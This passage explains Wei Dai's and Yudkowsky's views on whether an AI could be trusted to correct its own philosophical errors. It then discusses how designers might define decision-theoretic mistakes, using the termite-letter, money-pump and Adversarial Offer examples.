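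A critic asked Dai how anyone could trust an AI to remove its flaws if nobody could check that it had done so. Dai guesses that a roughly correct way of doing philosophy may correct its own errors, whereas a roughly correct decision theory may not. He still regards an AI that does philosophy badly as a serious risk. For example, it might spend too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent a reason to commit to a harsh demand, as the human does in Slepnev's game. Yudkowsky has been skeptical of asking an AI to answer a philosophical question that its designers don't know how to solve, because they would have no good reason to believe that its method led to the right answer.

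Dai's point also applies to the class of problems in which a restricted agent may use its theory. To certify that the theory works there, designers have to say what would count as a mistake. They might define a mistake as choosing an option that leaves the agent with less money than another would have, but decision theories disagree about how much the other option would have left it. A CDT homeowner who receives the termite letter thinks paying would waste $1,000, while an EDT homeowner thinks refusing would mean losing $1,000,000.

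A narrower definition is easier to check. Designers could count a series of trades as a mistake if it loses money whatever happens. This would catch the professor's $60 in bribes and the $0.20 fee on Monday, but it would miss a single purchase in the Adversarial Offer, because one buyer in four comes out $2 ahead.
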